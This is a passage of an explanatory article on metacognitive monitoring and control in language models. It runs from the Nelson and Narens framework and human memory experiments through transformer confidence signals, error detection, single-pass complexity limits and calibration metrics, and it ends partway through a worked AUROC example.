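# Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive control in language models

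## The two-level model of metacognition and how a language model produces text

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Monitoring means judging how the thinking is going, such as whether one has learned a chapter or answered a question correctly. Control means acting on that judgment, for example by studying longer or declining to answer. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who reads, relates the material to what they already remember, fills gaps by inference and memorises. At the same time, the student tracks how well this is working and adjusts it.

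The two-level model of metacognition comes from research on human memory. Researchers working on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began using the word "metacognition" rather loosely around 2023. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*; many papers apply the term to any system that reviews and revises its output. The older division between monitoring and control is more useful because it separates two faults that look the same from outside. When a model states something false, there may have been no signal anywhere that the answer was wrong, or there may have been a signal that had no effect.

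### Two levels and two directions of flow

The standard account of the division comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. It has three principles.

The first principle is that cognitive processes split into two or more interrelated levels. The object level does the task, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level supervises it. The terms go back to the mathematician David Hilbert's "metamathematics" and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's "metalanguage". The second principle is that the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, for instance a mental simulation of it. Nelson and Narens rely here on a 1970 argument by Conant and Ashby that whatever steers a process from its present state to a goal state needs a model of that process.

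The third principle defines monitoring and control by the direction in which information flows. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates the model there. In control, it flows from the meta level to the object level, where it starts, continues or stops an action, or changes the process itself. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone gives the meta level no information about the object level, just as speaking doesn't tell the speaker what is happening at the other end of the line, so monitoring has to be a logically separate component.

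The meta level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. Nelson and Narens give examples of systems that lack part of this structure. A spy, or a time traveller who may not affect history, has information about a system but no power over it. Two department chairmen who tell each other about their departments exchange information as equals, and neither is "meta" to the other.

The example of the chairmen shows that the levels are roles rather than separate parts. Nelson and Narens call them "structures" in one place, but their principles assign neither level to a location, and a chairman who supervises nobody in that conversation could be a supervisor in his own department. A process counts as meta because of its relation to another process, so the framework can apply to a network without anyone finding a metacognition module inside it. An internal number that rises when the answer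 is wrong is not enough to make a meta level, because something must also receive that number as information about the task process and be able to change that process.

An old objection to all such schemes is that the supervisor would need a supervisor, and so on without end. Nelson and Narens remark that more than two levels are possible and stop at two because their article needs no more, which does not answer the objection. But a reply can be built from their assumption that a memory search runs automatically once a person has started it. If an object-level process can run without supervision from moment to moment, a meta-level process can too, though nothing then catches its mistakes.

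Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own internal processes. An early astronomer accepted the view through a telescope as given, while a specialist in optics studies what the telescope shows correctly and what it distorts. Nelson and Narens take the specialist's approach to reports of confidence, treating them as data to explain. Such reports are worth studying even when they are inaccurate, because a person may still use a distorted judgment to decide what to do next.

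### Four judgments and when people make them

Nelson and Narens order the main monitoring judgments by when they occur in learning and remembering. An ease-of-learning judgment comes before study and predicts which items will be hard to learn. A judgment of learning comes during or after study and predicts whether a person will still recall an item on a later test if they can recall it now. A feeling of knowing concerns an item the person cannot currently recall and predicts, for instance, whether they would recognise the answer among several options. A confidence judgment comes after an answer and assesses whether it was correct.

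The three predictive judgments correlate only weakly with one another, so they probably draw on different information. They also differ in accuracy. The usual yardstick is gamma, which takes all pairs of items that differ both in rating and in outcome, and compares the number of pairs in which the higher-rated item did better (C) with the number in which it did worse (D):

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A gamma of 1 means that the ratings order every such pair correctly, and a gamma of 0 means that they carry no information about order. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, judgments of learning predicted recall four weeks later with a gamma of .31, and ease-of-learning judgments predicted it with a gamma of .12.

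Nelson and Narens had one person try to recall answers while a second watched and a third saw only the questions. All three then predicted which of the missed answers the first person would recognise. The first person predicted better than the third, with the second in between, so people have some private information about their own memory. In related work, however, the share of people in general who recall an answer predicted recognition better (.38) than the individual's own feeling of knowing (.28). A judgment about one's own memory can therefore be fairly accurate simply because some questions are harder than others for everyone.

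Papers on language models use these names with different meanings. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses "judgment of learning" for a model's rating, between 0 and 1, of an answer it has just produced. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) uses the term in the same way, by analogy. In the original terms, this rating is confidence after answering, because it assesses a past answer and doesn't predict the result of a later test. Early results suggested that people judge their learning better after a short delay, because they then have to draw on long-term memory. That finding doesn't carry over to a model rating an answer that is still in its context.

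The meaning of "feeling of knowing" has also changed, though less. Both papers use it for a rating that the model gives before it tries to answer, whether or not it would have failed. This resembles the very fast preliminary feeling that, in Nelson and Narens's account, determines whether a person begins a memory search at all, as when a quiz-show contestant presses the buzzer before having the answer. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) argues that reasoning systems which generate an answer and then verify it leave out this early stage. The paper proposes a design but does not test it experimentally.

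### When monitoring fails and control carries on

Nelson and Narens mention students who were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it. On the test they recalled 49 percent. They may have misjudged their own learning, or judged it correctly and stopped anyway. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter has to record the judgment, the decision and the outcome for each item separately.

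Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, let people withhold answers. In their model, a person retrieves a best candidate answer and then monitors it by assessing the probability that it is right, P<sub>a</sub>. Control is the decision to volunteer the answer if P<sub>a</sub> is at least as high as a response criterion, P<sub>rc</sub>, and to withhold it otherwise. The criterion depends on the stakes. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, volunteering an answer that has probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

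In the first experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and state how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could skip questions, and they gained one shekel for each right answer and lost either one or ten for each wrong one. Under the formula, the best criterion was .50 for the one-shekel penalty and .91 for the ten-shekel penalty. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated the students' actual criteria at .61 and .84, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. A threshold on confidence accounted for 92 percent of their decisions to answer or skip.

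Being able to skip questions made the students' answers much more accurate. Students who had to produce their own answers, rather than choose among five, got 46.7 percent right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip, 76.4 percent of the answers they gave were right under the mild penalty and 88.1 percent under the harsh one. But they also skipped some questions they could have answered correctly, so the share of all questions they got right fell to about 38 percent. Confidence predicted correctness with a gamma of .87 and the decision to answer with a gamma of .97, which means the students relied on their confidence somewhat more than its accuracy justified.

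In the second experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith tried to make monitoring less accurate by mixing deceptive questions with ordinary ones. Deceptive questions tend to bring a wrong answer to mind with a strong sense of certainty. For example, many people confidently answer Sydney instead of Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia.

| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
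|---|---|---|
| Confidence and correctness (gamma) | .90 | .26 |
| Confidence and decision to answer (gamma) | .95 | .88 |
| Correct when forced to answer | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Correct among answers given freely | 75.0% | 21.0% |

On the deceptive questions, confidence was almost unrelated to correctness, yet the students relied on it almost as closely as before when deciding whether to answer. The option to skip, which had helped a great deal on ordinary questions, raised their accuracy by only nine percentage points. Difficulty does not explain the difference, because Koriat and Goldsmith also tested a mix of ordinary and very hard questions, on which students got only 11.2 percent right when forced to answer and 63.0 percent right when allowed to skip.

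In this case, control worked but monitoring did not. The reverse, good monitoring without control, does not arise by itself in these experiments, but the forced test imposes it because its rules kept the students from acting on useful doubts. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests that adapts the choice between volunteering and withholding answers to language models, allows for both failures. A system may have accurate information about its answers and not adjust its behaviour, or it may apply a blanket policy, such as withholding nearly everything, without telling right answers from wrong ones.

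### From a question to an answer, one token at a time

Suppose a user asks a language model the same question, "What is the capital of Australia?" The software first splits the text into tokens, about seven in this case, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers the model computes at each layer for each token position are its activations.

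Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring information to each position from earlier positions, but never from later ones. At the question mark, for example, the layer compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector at every position so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values". This brings information about "capital" and "Australia" to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the answer. Then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector it received and passes the sum on.

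From the vector at the last position, after the last layer, the model computes one score *z* for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)

One such run through the layers is called a forward pass. In an invented example, it gives "Canberra" a probability of .70, "Sydney" .20 and everything else .10. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these values, called log-probabilities, which are −0.36 for "Canberra" and −1.61 for "Sydney". Logarithms are convenient because an answer often takes several tokens, and they turn the product of the tokens' probabilities into a sum. If the vocabulary splits the name into "Can" and "berra", with probabilities of .70 and .99, the whole name has a probability of about .69.

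The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This token loop produces everything a model writes, including any reasoning before the answer. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. Later passes work from the text so far and the activations at earlier positions, which attention can reach. If the random draw gives "Sydney", the next pass takes "Sydney" as part of its input. The loop itself has no step that checks whether Sydney is right. The model may go on to write that Sydney is the largest city and Canberra the capital, or it may continue as though Sydney were right.

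Token probabilities reflect wording as well as content, so the .70 can't be read as a 70 percent chance that the answer is right. For example, a model that would answer "The capital is Canberra" puts much of its first-token probability on "The", which doesn't measure its doubt about the city. Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is, and its reply is called verbal confidence. The model produces this reply through the same token loop, so it is an open question whether the rating is first-order, drawing on the signal that chose the answer, or second-order, drawing on a partly independent evaluation that can conflict with that signal.

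Another method combines the two. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the question "Can you solve this problem correctly?" to a model and compares the probabilities of two possible replies:

J = P("Yes") / [P("Yes") + P("No")]

If "Yes" has a probability of .6 and "No" of .2, J is .75. The experiment used mathematics problems and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the question at several points along a solution that the model had already written. As the model saw more of the solution, J moved closer to 0 or 1, showing greater certainty, and better matched the model's final yes or no. J could match this verdict even if the verdict was wrong. The result shows that a model's "feeling of knowing" depends on the text it has accumulated as well as on the question.

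A third method uses the model's activations instead of its output. Kale trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations **h** at one layer and estimates the probability that the answer is right as σ(**w** · **h** + b). Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but it doesn't show whether the language model uses that information.

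The meta level is the hardest of the psychological terms to apply to language models. Cao and colleagues treat the attempts at a solution as the object level, and the model's self-ratings and a rule for when to retry as the meta level. The rule is a small classifier separate from the language model, so part of the meta level in their system is ordinary software. Other researchers look for the meta level inside a single network.

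| Psychological term | Usual stand-in for a language model |
|---|---|
| Object level | The forward passes that produce the answer |
| Meta level | Disputed: later text from the same model, a second call to a model, or a program around it |
| Monitoring | Log-probabilities, verbal confidence, or a probe's reading of the activations |
| Control | Abstaining, retrying, re-checking, or changing strategy |
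| Ease-of-learning judgment | No close match, as the model does not study for the test |
| Feeling of knowing | A rating before the answer, or the relative probability of "Yes" |
| Judgment of learning | A rating after the answer, which in people would be called confidence |
| Response criterion | A confidence threshold in the instructions or in the surrounding program |

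## Whether a transformer has room for a separate meta level

A meta level can be more or less independent of the process it supervises, even if it is not a dedicated module. For example, a writer and an editor can both evaluate the same draft, but an editor reading it for the first time is less likely to share the writer's mistakes. For a language model, "separate" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last.

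### What "separate" could mean

At minimum, a separate meta level requires a signal in the model's activations that can count against the answer the model has just written. If the model writes "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the signal should be able to count against "Sydney" and in favour of "Canberra". A signal that always supports the answer just written may vary in strength, but it never points to a better one.

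It is harder to show that a signal is about the object level and not just a by-product of it. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* applies a strict version of this distinction to people. Participants' ratings of their control over an outcome varied with sensory noise, but this could happen simply because people give a noisy cue less weight. The ratings would count as metacognitive only if people also drew on an estimate of how noisy their own senses are. Token probabilities are ambiguous in the same way. They spread out when a model retrieves a fact poorly, but the spread need not represent poor retrieval.

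A third requirement is a causal route from the signal to action. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) define monitoring as metacognitive only when the system can use what it tracks for later evaluation or control. A successful probe is not enough to show monitoring in this sense. The condition is a good one as long as the information only has to be available to the system, not actually used. Otherwise, Koriat and Goldsmith's students would have begun monitoring only when they were allowed to skip questions, which would be an odd conclusion.

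The strongest demand is that the meta level be a part that can be damaged on its own. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, list cases of such damage in people and animals. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to the visual cortex can discriminate between stimuli well above chance, yet are poor at telling which trials they got right. If damage can impair the judgment but spare the performance, the two must depend on partly different machinery. A transformer could meet the other three demands and fail this one, because the same layers might both produce the answer and evaluate it.

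### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw also explain mathematically what a person needs to notice an error in a choice they have already made. In their example, a person decides whether a stimulus is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1) using noisy internal evidence, X<sub>act</sub>, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation σ. They answer "right" if X<sub>act</sub> is positive and "left" otherwise. Their confidence is the probability that this answer is correct, given a second internal quantity, X<sub>conf</sub>.

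In the first-order model, X<sub>conf</sub> and X<sub>act</sub> are the same quantity. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X<sub>act</sub>| / σ²))

With σ = 1 and X<sub>act</sub> = −0.3, the person answers "left" with a confidence of .65. Weaker evidence brings confidence closer to .5 but never below it, because evidence favouring "right" would have made the person answer "right". Fleming and Daw define error detection as judging an alternative more likely to be correct than the chosen answer. With two options, that means a confidence below .5, so a first-order process can't detect its own errors.

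In the second-order model, X<sub>act</sub> and X<sub>conf</sub> are different samples that may be correlated. The person evaluates their own choice, a, much as they would evaluate someone else's:

P(d | X<sub>conf</sub>, a) ∝ P(d | X<sub>conf</sub>) × P(a | X<sub>conf</sub>, d)

The first factor is how strongly the evaluator's evidence supports direction d. The second is how likely the decision process was to produce this choice if d were the true direction. Suppose the two samples are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, which makes the decision process right 84 percent of the time. The person answers "left", but X<sub>conf</sub> is 1. This evidence favours "right" by about 7.4 to 1, while the reliability of the decision process favours "left" by about 5.3 to 1. Together they favour "right" by 1.4 to 1, so confidence in "left" is .42 and the person detects an error. If X<sub>conf</sub>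 had been 0, the evidence would have been neutral, but confidence would still have been .84 because the decision process is usually right. The evaluation therefore contains information about the object level itself, as the stricter of the demands above requires.

Error detection works best when X<sub>conf</sub> is accurate. It disappears when the two samples are equally noisy and their correlation approaches 1, because they then become the same sample.

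Fleming and Daw also describe a postdecisional model, in which X<sub>conf</sub> is X<sub>act</sub> plus new evidence that arrives after the choice. This model can detect errors too, since the new evidence may outweigh the old. They treat it as a special case of the second-order model. Error detection therefore requires confidence to draw on something that the choice did not. X<sub>conf</sub> and X<sub>act</sub> may differ only in time, because X<sub>conf</sub> can come from the same neural activity at a later moment. This matters for transformers because a single network does all the computation but runs many times.

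People's confidence typically rises with the strength of the evidence when they are right and falls with it when they are wrong. All three models reproduce this pattern, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The second-order model makes the more specific prediction that making a choice gives people information about their internal state. Confidence ratings given after a choice should therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given before it, and should be lower overall. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports better separation in two experiments with people, and lower confidence in one of them.

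*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models, with log-probabilities in place of X<sub>act</sub>. If the software always picks the most probable token, no other token can have a higher log-probability. But an open question, unlike a two-way choice, has many possible answers, so the most probable one may have a probability of only .2. A first-order signal can then mark that answer as probably wrong without preferring any other. And if the software draws tokens at random, it may write "Sydney" when "Canberra" was more probable, so the first-order signal already conflicts with the text. A model that flags a wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily have second-order confidence.

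The experiment avoided the second complication by always taking the most probable token. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions, rated its confidence, and then judged whether each answer was correct. Kumaran and colleagues took only the wrong answers and tested how well two measures, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the model's verbal confidence, separated the errors it later judged wrong from those it judged correct. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, log-probability scored .481 and verbal confidence .737. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results overall. Other summaries of the token probabilities might do better than the average. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the model's judgment is a simple readout of the probabilities that produced the answer, and it is good evidence for a signal that can differ from those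 probabilities.

### Control inside one forward pass

Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward along the text, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Each direction limits control differently.

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. Suppose layer 30 computes a signal that the answer the model is forming is wrong. Layers 31 to 62 can use this signal to lower the score of that answer, or to raise the score of another answer or of "I'm not sure". They can also cancel something layer 10 added to the vector, by adding its opposite. But they can't run layer 10 again with a different query, so if a better search for the capital of Australia depends on layer 10, it has to wait for the next pass.

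A standard transformer runs every layer once for each token, so later layers can change the outcome of a single pass but can't prolong the search. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue, by contrast, can keep trying for a minute.

Training could work around part of this limit by giving later layers their own copies of the search machinery. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a network without loops can use each layer to imitate one step of a recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself. A single pass could therefore include an attempt, an evaluation and a second attempt, if training produced the necessary copies and they fitted into the available layers.

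### A wrong answer followed by "wait"

The token loop gives the model more room because every token it writes goes back in at the first layer. The question about Australia's capital, again with invented probabilities, shows how this could lead to a correction.

1. At the end of the question, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of .70 and "Sydney" .20. The software draws at random and gets "Sydney".
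2. The next pass takes in "Sydney" as an input. Attention can now compare it with "capital" and "Australia". The most probable next token is a full stop, and the software adds one.
3. At the full stop, attention can reach the whole answer. The middle layers compute a signal that "Sydney" doesn't fit the question, and the upper layers respond by raising the probability of "Wait" from .01 to .30. The software happens to draw "Wait".
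4. "Wait" enters at the first layer, so every layer can now take it into account. In the training text, a correction often follows this word, and the model gives a high probability to a phrase such as "the capital is".
5. After "is", the model has to retrieve a capital again, but this time with "Sydney" and "Wait" in its context. "Canberra" now has a probability of .95, and the software draws it.

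The model first has to produce a name, and once the answer is complete, it can assess that name. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

Monitoring and control both occur at the full stop, where information about the finished answer changes what the model writes next. This control can only add text, so "Sydney" stays on the page. It is also unreliable. In the example, the software would draw some other token 70 percent of the time, and the model might then continue as though Sydney were the capital. A reader would see no trace of the signal, even though it had influenced the probabilities.

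The word "Wait" in a model's output is weak evidence of monitoring. A model may have learned the habit from training text and write the word after right answers too, and once written, the word makes a correction more likely, whatever caused it. A better test is whether "Wait" follows wrong answers more often than right ones, and whether it becomes rarer when an experimenter removes the internal signal. Something inside the network must still determine when the model writes it, because the text before "Wait" contains no expression of doubt. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that when models reason in writing, signals computed within the forward pass must drive their decisions to backtrack.

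### What passes from one token to the next

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that written reasoning feeds only "token-level" traces back to the model. They conclude that a model reflecting on its own text imitates its outputs without simulating the mechanism behind them.

A forward pass leaves more for later passes than the token it produces. The software keeps the keys and values that each layer computed at earlier positions, and attention at later positions reads them. If layer 30 computes a mismatch at the full stop, layers 31 and above can use it at every later position, even if the model never expresses doubt in its text. Kumaran and colleagues confirmed that such stored activations matter. They replaced the activations just after an answer with those from another question, leaving the text unchanged, and this changed the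 confidence that Gemma reported.

However, the model's weights and the full text completely determine the stored activations. If the software deleted the activations and ran the same text through the network again, it would recover them. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this when they pasted a model's earlier answer into a new prompt instead of having the model generate it again. Storing the activations saves later passes from recomputing them, but it does not give the model a private record that could contradict the visible text.

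Stored activations also never move down the stack. A signal from layer 30 can reach only layer 31 or higher at a later position, and each further step must also go to a higher layer, until the path ends at layer 62. So a chain of computation that runs through stored activations alone has at most 62 steps, however long the text is. Only a written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can think beyond its fixed depth only by writing down intermediate results and reading them again, which severely limits how much information gets through. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector at each position and layer of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers.

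Only tokens let the computation start again from the first layer, so the sceptical claim is right about depth. It is wrong about content, because the later layers receive far more information than the tokens carry. The claim also belongs to an argument about a much higher standard. Zhang and colleagues ask what a system would need to keep improving itself, and they require a sufficiently complete description of the system, including its weights. Nelson and Narens require only a model of the object level that is good enough to steer it. An estimate of the chance of being right may be enough for deciding whether to answer a trivia question.

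### Whether anything can be damaged alone

So far, there is little evidence that a transformer's evaluation of an answer depends on parts that an experimenter can disable without affecting the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations just after the answer with an average value, its error detection hardly changed, because the last token of the answer carried much the same signal. Replacing the activations at that last token did disrupt error detection, but they also hold part of the answer, so the damage isn't specific to monitoring.

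Gurnee and colleagues damaged Claude Sonnet 4.5 more selectively. They identified a set of internal representations, the "J-space", that correspond to words the model is ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In another test, they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but kept writing in Spanish when it continued the passage.

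These interventions separate flexible processing from automatic processing, but they do not separate supervision from the task, because multi-step reasoning is itself an object-level activity and suppressing the J-space impairs it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the study, suggest a more direct test of whether the J-space encodes confidence and error detection. Gurnee and colleagues did find the word "damn" there after the model had failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid, which looks like an error signal. To satisfy the strongest demand, though, they would have to remove such signals and show that the model still answered as well as before but no longer detected its mistakes.

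### How much one pass can compute

Even if a transformer has no separable meta level, we can ask whether a network with a fixed number of layers is powerful enough to evaluate its own work. Complexity theory, the study of how much time or hardware a problem requires, partly answers this question, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) review the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

The main result, proved by Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, is that in a single pass, a transformer whose numbers have a precision of about log n bits, where n is the input length, can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of "not", "and", "or" and "majority" gates when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n and the depth, the longest path from input to output, stays constant. A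 majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and connects them. Attention averages many numbers, which requires majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the circuit's depth. A constant number of bits of precision confines transformers to a smaller class without majority gates, while unlimited precision could make them more powerful. Chiang (2024) showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* that the TC⁰ limit holds even at precisions far beyond what is practical.

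Deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected is a problem that probably lies outside the class. The obvious method follows the links one at a time, and the number of links to follow can grow with the size of the network. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses this as an example of a problem that a transformer of limited depth probably can't solve for networks of every size unless it writes out intermediate steps.

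Written steps extend the range of problems, but only if there are enough of them:

| Steps the transformer may write for an input of length n | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About n | All problems solvable in linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
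| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The results for about n steps and for polynomially many steps use a simplified form of attention that averages over the top-scoring positions. Researchers prove that written steps add this much power by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, and this text serves as the machine's memory. At every pass, the transformer adds up the earlier movements to find the head's position, looks up the last symbol written there, and writes the next step.

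These theorems have limited bearing on real models. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, although most experts believe it is. The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded length, so it doesn't rule out a correct answer to any particular question. A theorem about what some transformer could compute also doesn't show what a real one learns to compute.

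Zhang and colleagues cite the limit as one reason current models can't fully simulate themselves. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they require a system to model its own self-modelling to any depth. Ordinary monitoring needs much less, because a network can compute a confidence score as a weighted sum of its activations and abstain if the score is below a threshold. Both steps are well within TC<sup>0</sup>.

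Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. If a model has written out a route between two points, the next pass only has to confirm that each pair of neighbouring points on it is linked, and it can check all the pairs at once. A single pass could therefore verify a route that it could not have found. The limit on a single pass does matter when the model gives a bare answer such as "not connected", because there is no working to check and an evaluator has to solve the original problem again. Written reasoning thus makes harder problems solvable and also makes monitoring easier, because it leaves steps that a shallow network can check.

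### Adding a loop

The brain keeps a thought active through recurrent circuits, which a standard transformer lacks within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache count this among the key differences between the two, though they allow that the network's depth and the token loop may partly compensate. Several designs add recurrence to the transformer. The Universal Transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, which allows any number of iterations, but Zhang and colleagues note that it loses some of the efficiency of parallel training and the guarantee that the computation will stop. Another design, Coconut, feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input in place of a word, so information can return from the top of the network to the bottom without being reduced to a single token.

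The design with the boldest claims about metacognition is the State Stream Transformer. Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, argues that ordinary transformers lose something by rebuilding their internal state for every token. In the new design, each layer keeps its output from the previous pass, C, and mixes a little of it into its current vector **h** after the attention step:

**h**′ = (1 − α)**h** + α · norm(C)

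Here "norm" rescales the stored vector, and α sets how much of the old state persists. The layer's small network then processes **h**′, and its output becomes the new C. The model also runs two to four passes for each token before writing anything. Aviss applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, without changing its weights. The best value of α was usually about .027.

With the loop, the model scored 89.01 percent on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 91.04 percent on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Aviss reports that both scores are substantially higher than the unmodified model's. In the qualitative tests, both versions used the same weights and always took the most probable token, so the added mechanism must have caused the differences in their output.

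The evidence that the mechanism produces metacognition is much weaker. Aviss infers metacognition from what the model writes because it seems the best explanation, a method the paper calls "abductive reasoning". But the extra passes give the model more computation per token, which could raise its mathematics scores without any monitoring. The loop also disturbs the network, which was trained without it. At a setting of .015, the model told a joke that began "Why did did the coffee bean", and at .5 it repeated itself endlessly. The same disturbance could produce unusual remarks about the model's own thinking.

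The number of passes is another problem for the claim. Deciding how long to work on a task is a classic example of metacognitive control, but in this design the network doesn't make that decision from a signal of its own. The number of passes is a setting, which Aviss recommends increasing for harder tasks.

The loop doesn't remove the restriction on control within a pass either. Each layer receives its own earlier output, so a signal of doubt computed in layer 30 returns to layer 30 and can't reach layer 10. Coconut is better suited to carrying such a signal to earlier layers because it routes back to the first layer. A convincing test of either design would be to find a signal in the recurrent state that separates right answers from wrong ones, change it without changing the text, and check whether the model then reconsiders its answer.

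## Measuring monitoring from answers and confidence reports

Most researchers who measure monitoring in language models use the method Koriat and Goldsmith used with students, rather than looking at activations. They collect an answer and a confidence report for each question, mark the answers, and calculate how closely the confidence follows the marks.

### Where the confidence comes from

If the software gives access to token probabilities, the cheapest measure is the probability of the answer itself. Longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms over the answer's L tokens:

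log-probability confidence = (1/L) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(t<sub>i</sub> | all earlier tokens)

If "Can" has a probability of .70 and "berra" .99, the average log probability is −0.18, which is equivalent to a probability of .83 per token. Cacioli describes this as a measure of fluency rather than a pure metacognitive signal, and a familiar phrase can be fluent even when it is false.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model judge its own answer. They put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model gave to (A), which they call P(True).

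Agreement across samples measures confidence without access to the model's probabilities. The researcher samples ten answers to the same question, and if seven are "Canberra", the confidence in "Canberra" is .7. This method counts different wordings of the same answer together, but it takes ten times the computation of a single answer and needs a rule for deciding which answers match. It also assigns a confidence of 1 to a wrong answer if the model gives that answer every time.

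A researcher can ask a model for verbal confidence before or after it answers. A report given before the answer is a forecast, like a feeling of knowing, while one given afterwards can take the answer into account. These tests don't show how the network computes the reported confidence, which is a question about its activations. Researchers can also infer confidence from behaviour by letting the model withdraw an answer or bet points on it, but a bet also depends on how the model weighs gains against losses.

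### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

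Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of .5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Without ties, AUROC is the psychologists' gamma on a different scale, equal to (γ + 1)/2.

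Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right, and two methods, A and B, assign confidences to the same ten answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Method A | .6 | .6 | .6 | .6 | .6 | .8 | .8 | .8 | .8 | .8 |
| Method B | .98 | .98 | .98 | .92 | .92 | .98 | .98 | .98 | .98 | .92 |

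Method A is perfectly calibrated. Three of the five answers at .6 are right, and so are four of the five at .8, so ECE is 0. But it discriminates poorly. Of the 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has higher confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 3, and the two are tied in 10. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or .62. A user who accepted only the answers at .8 would accept one wrong answer and reject three right ones.

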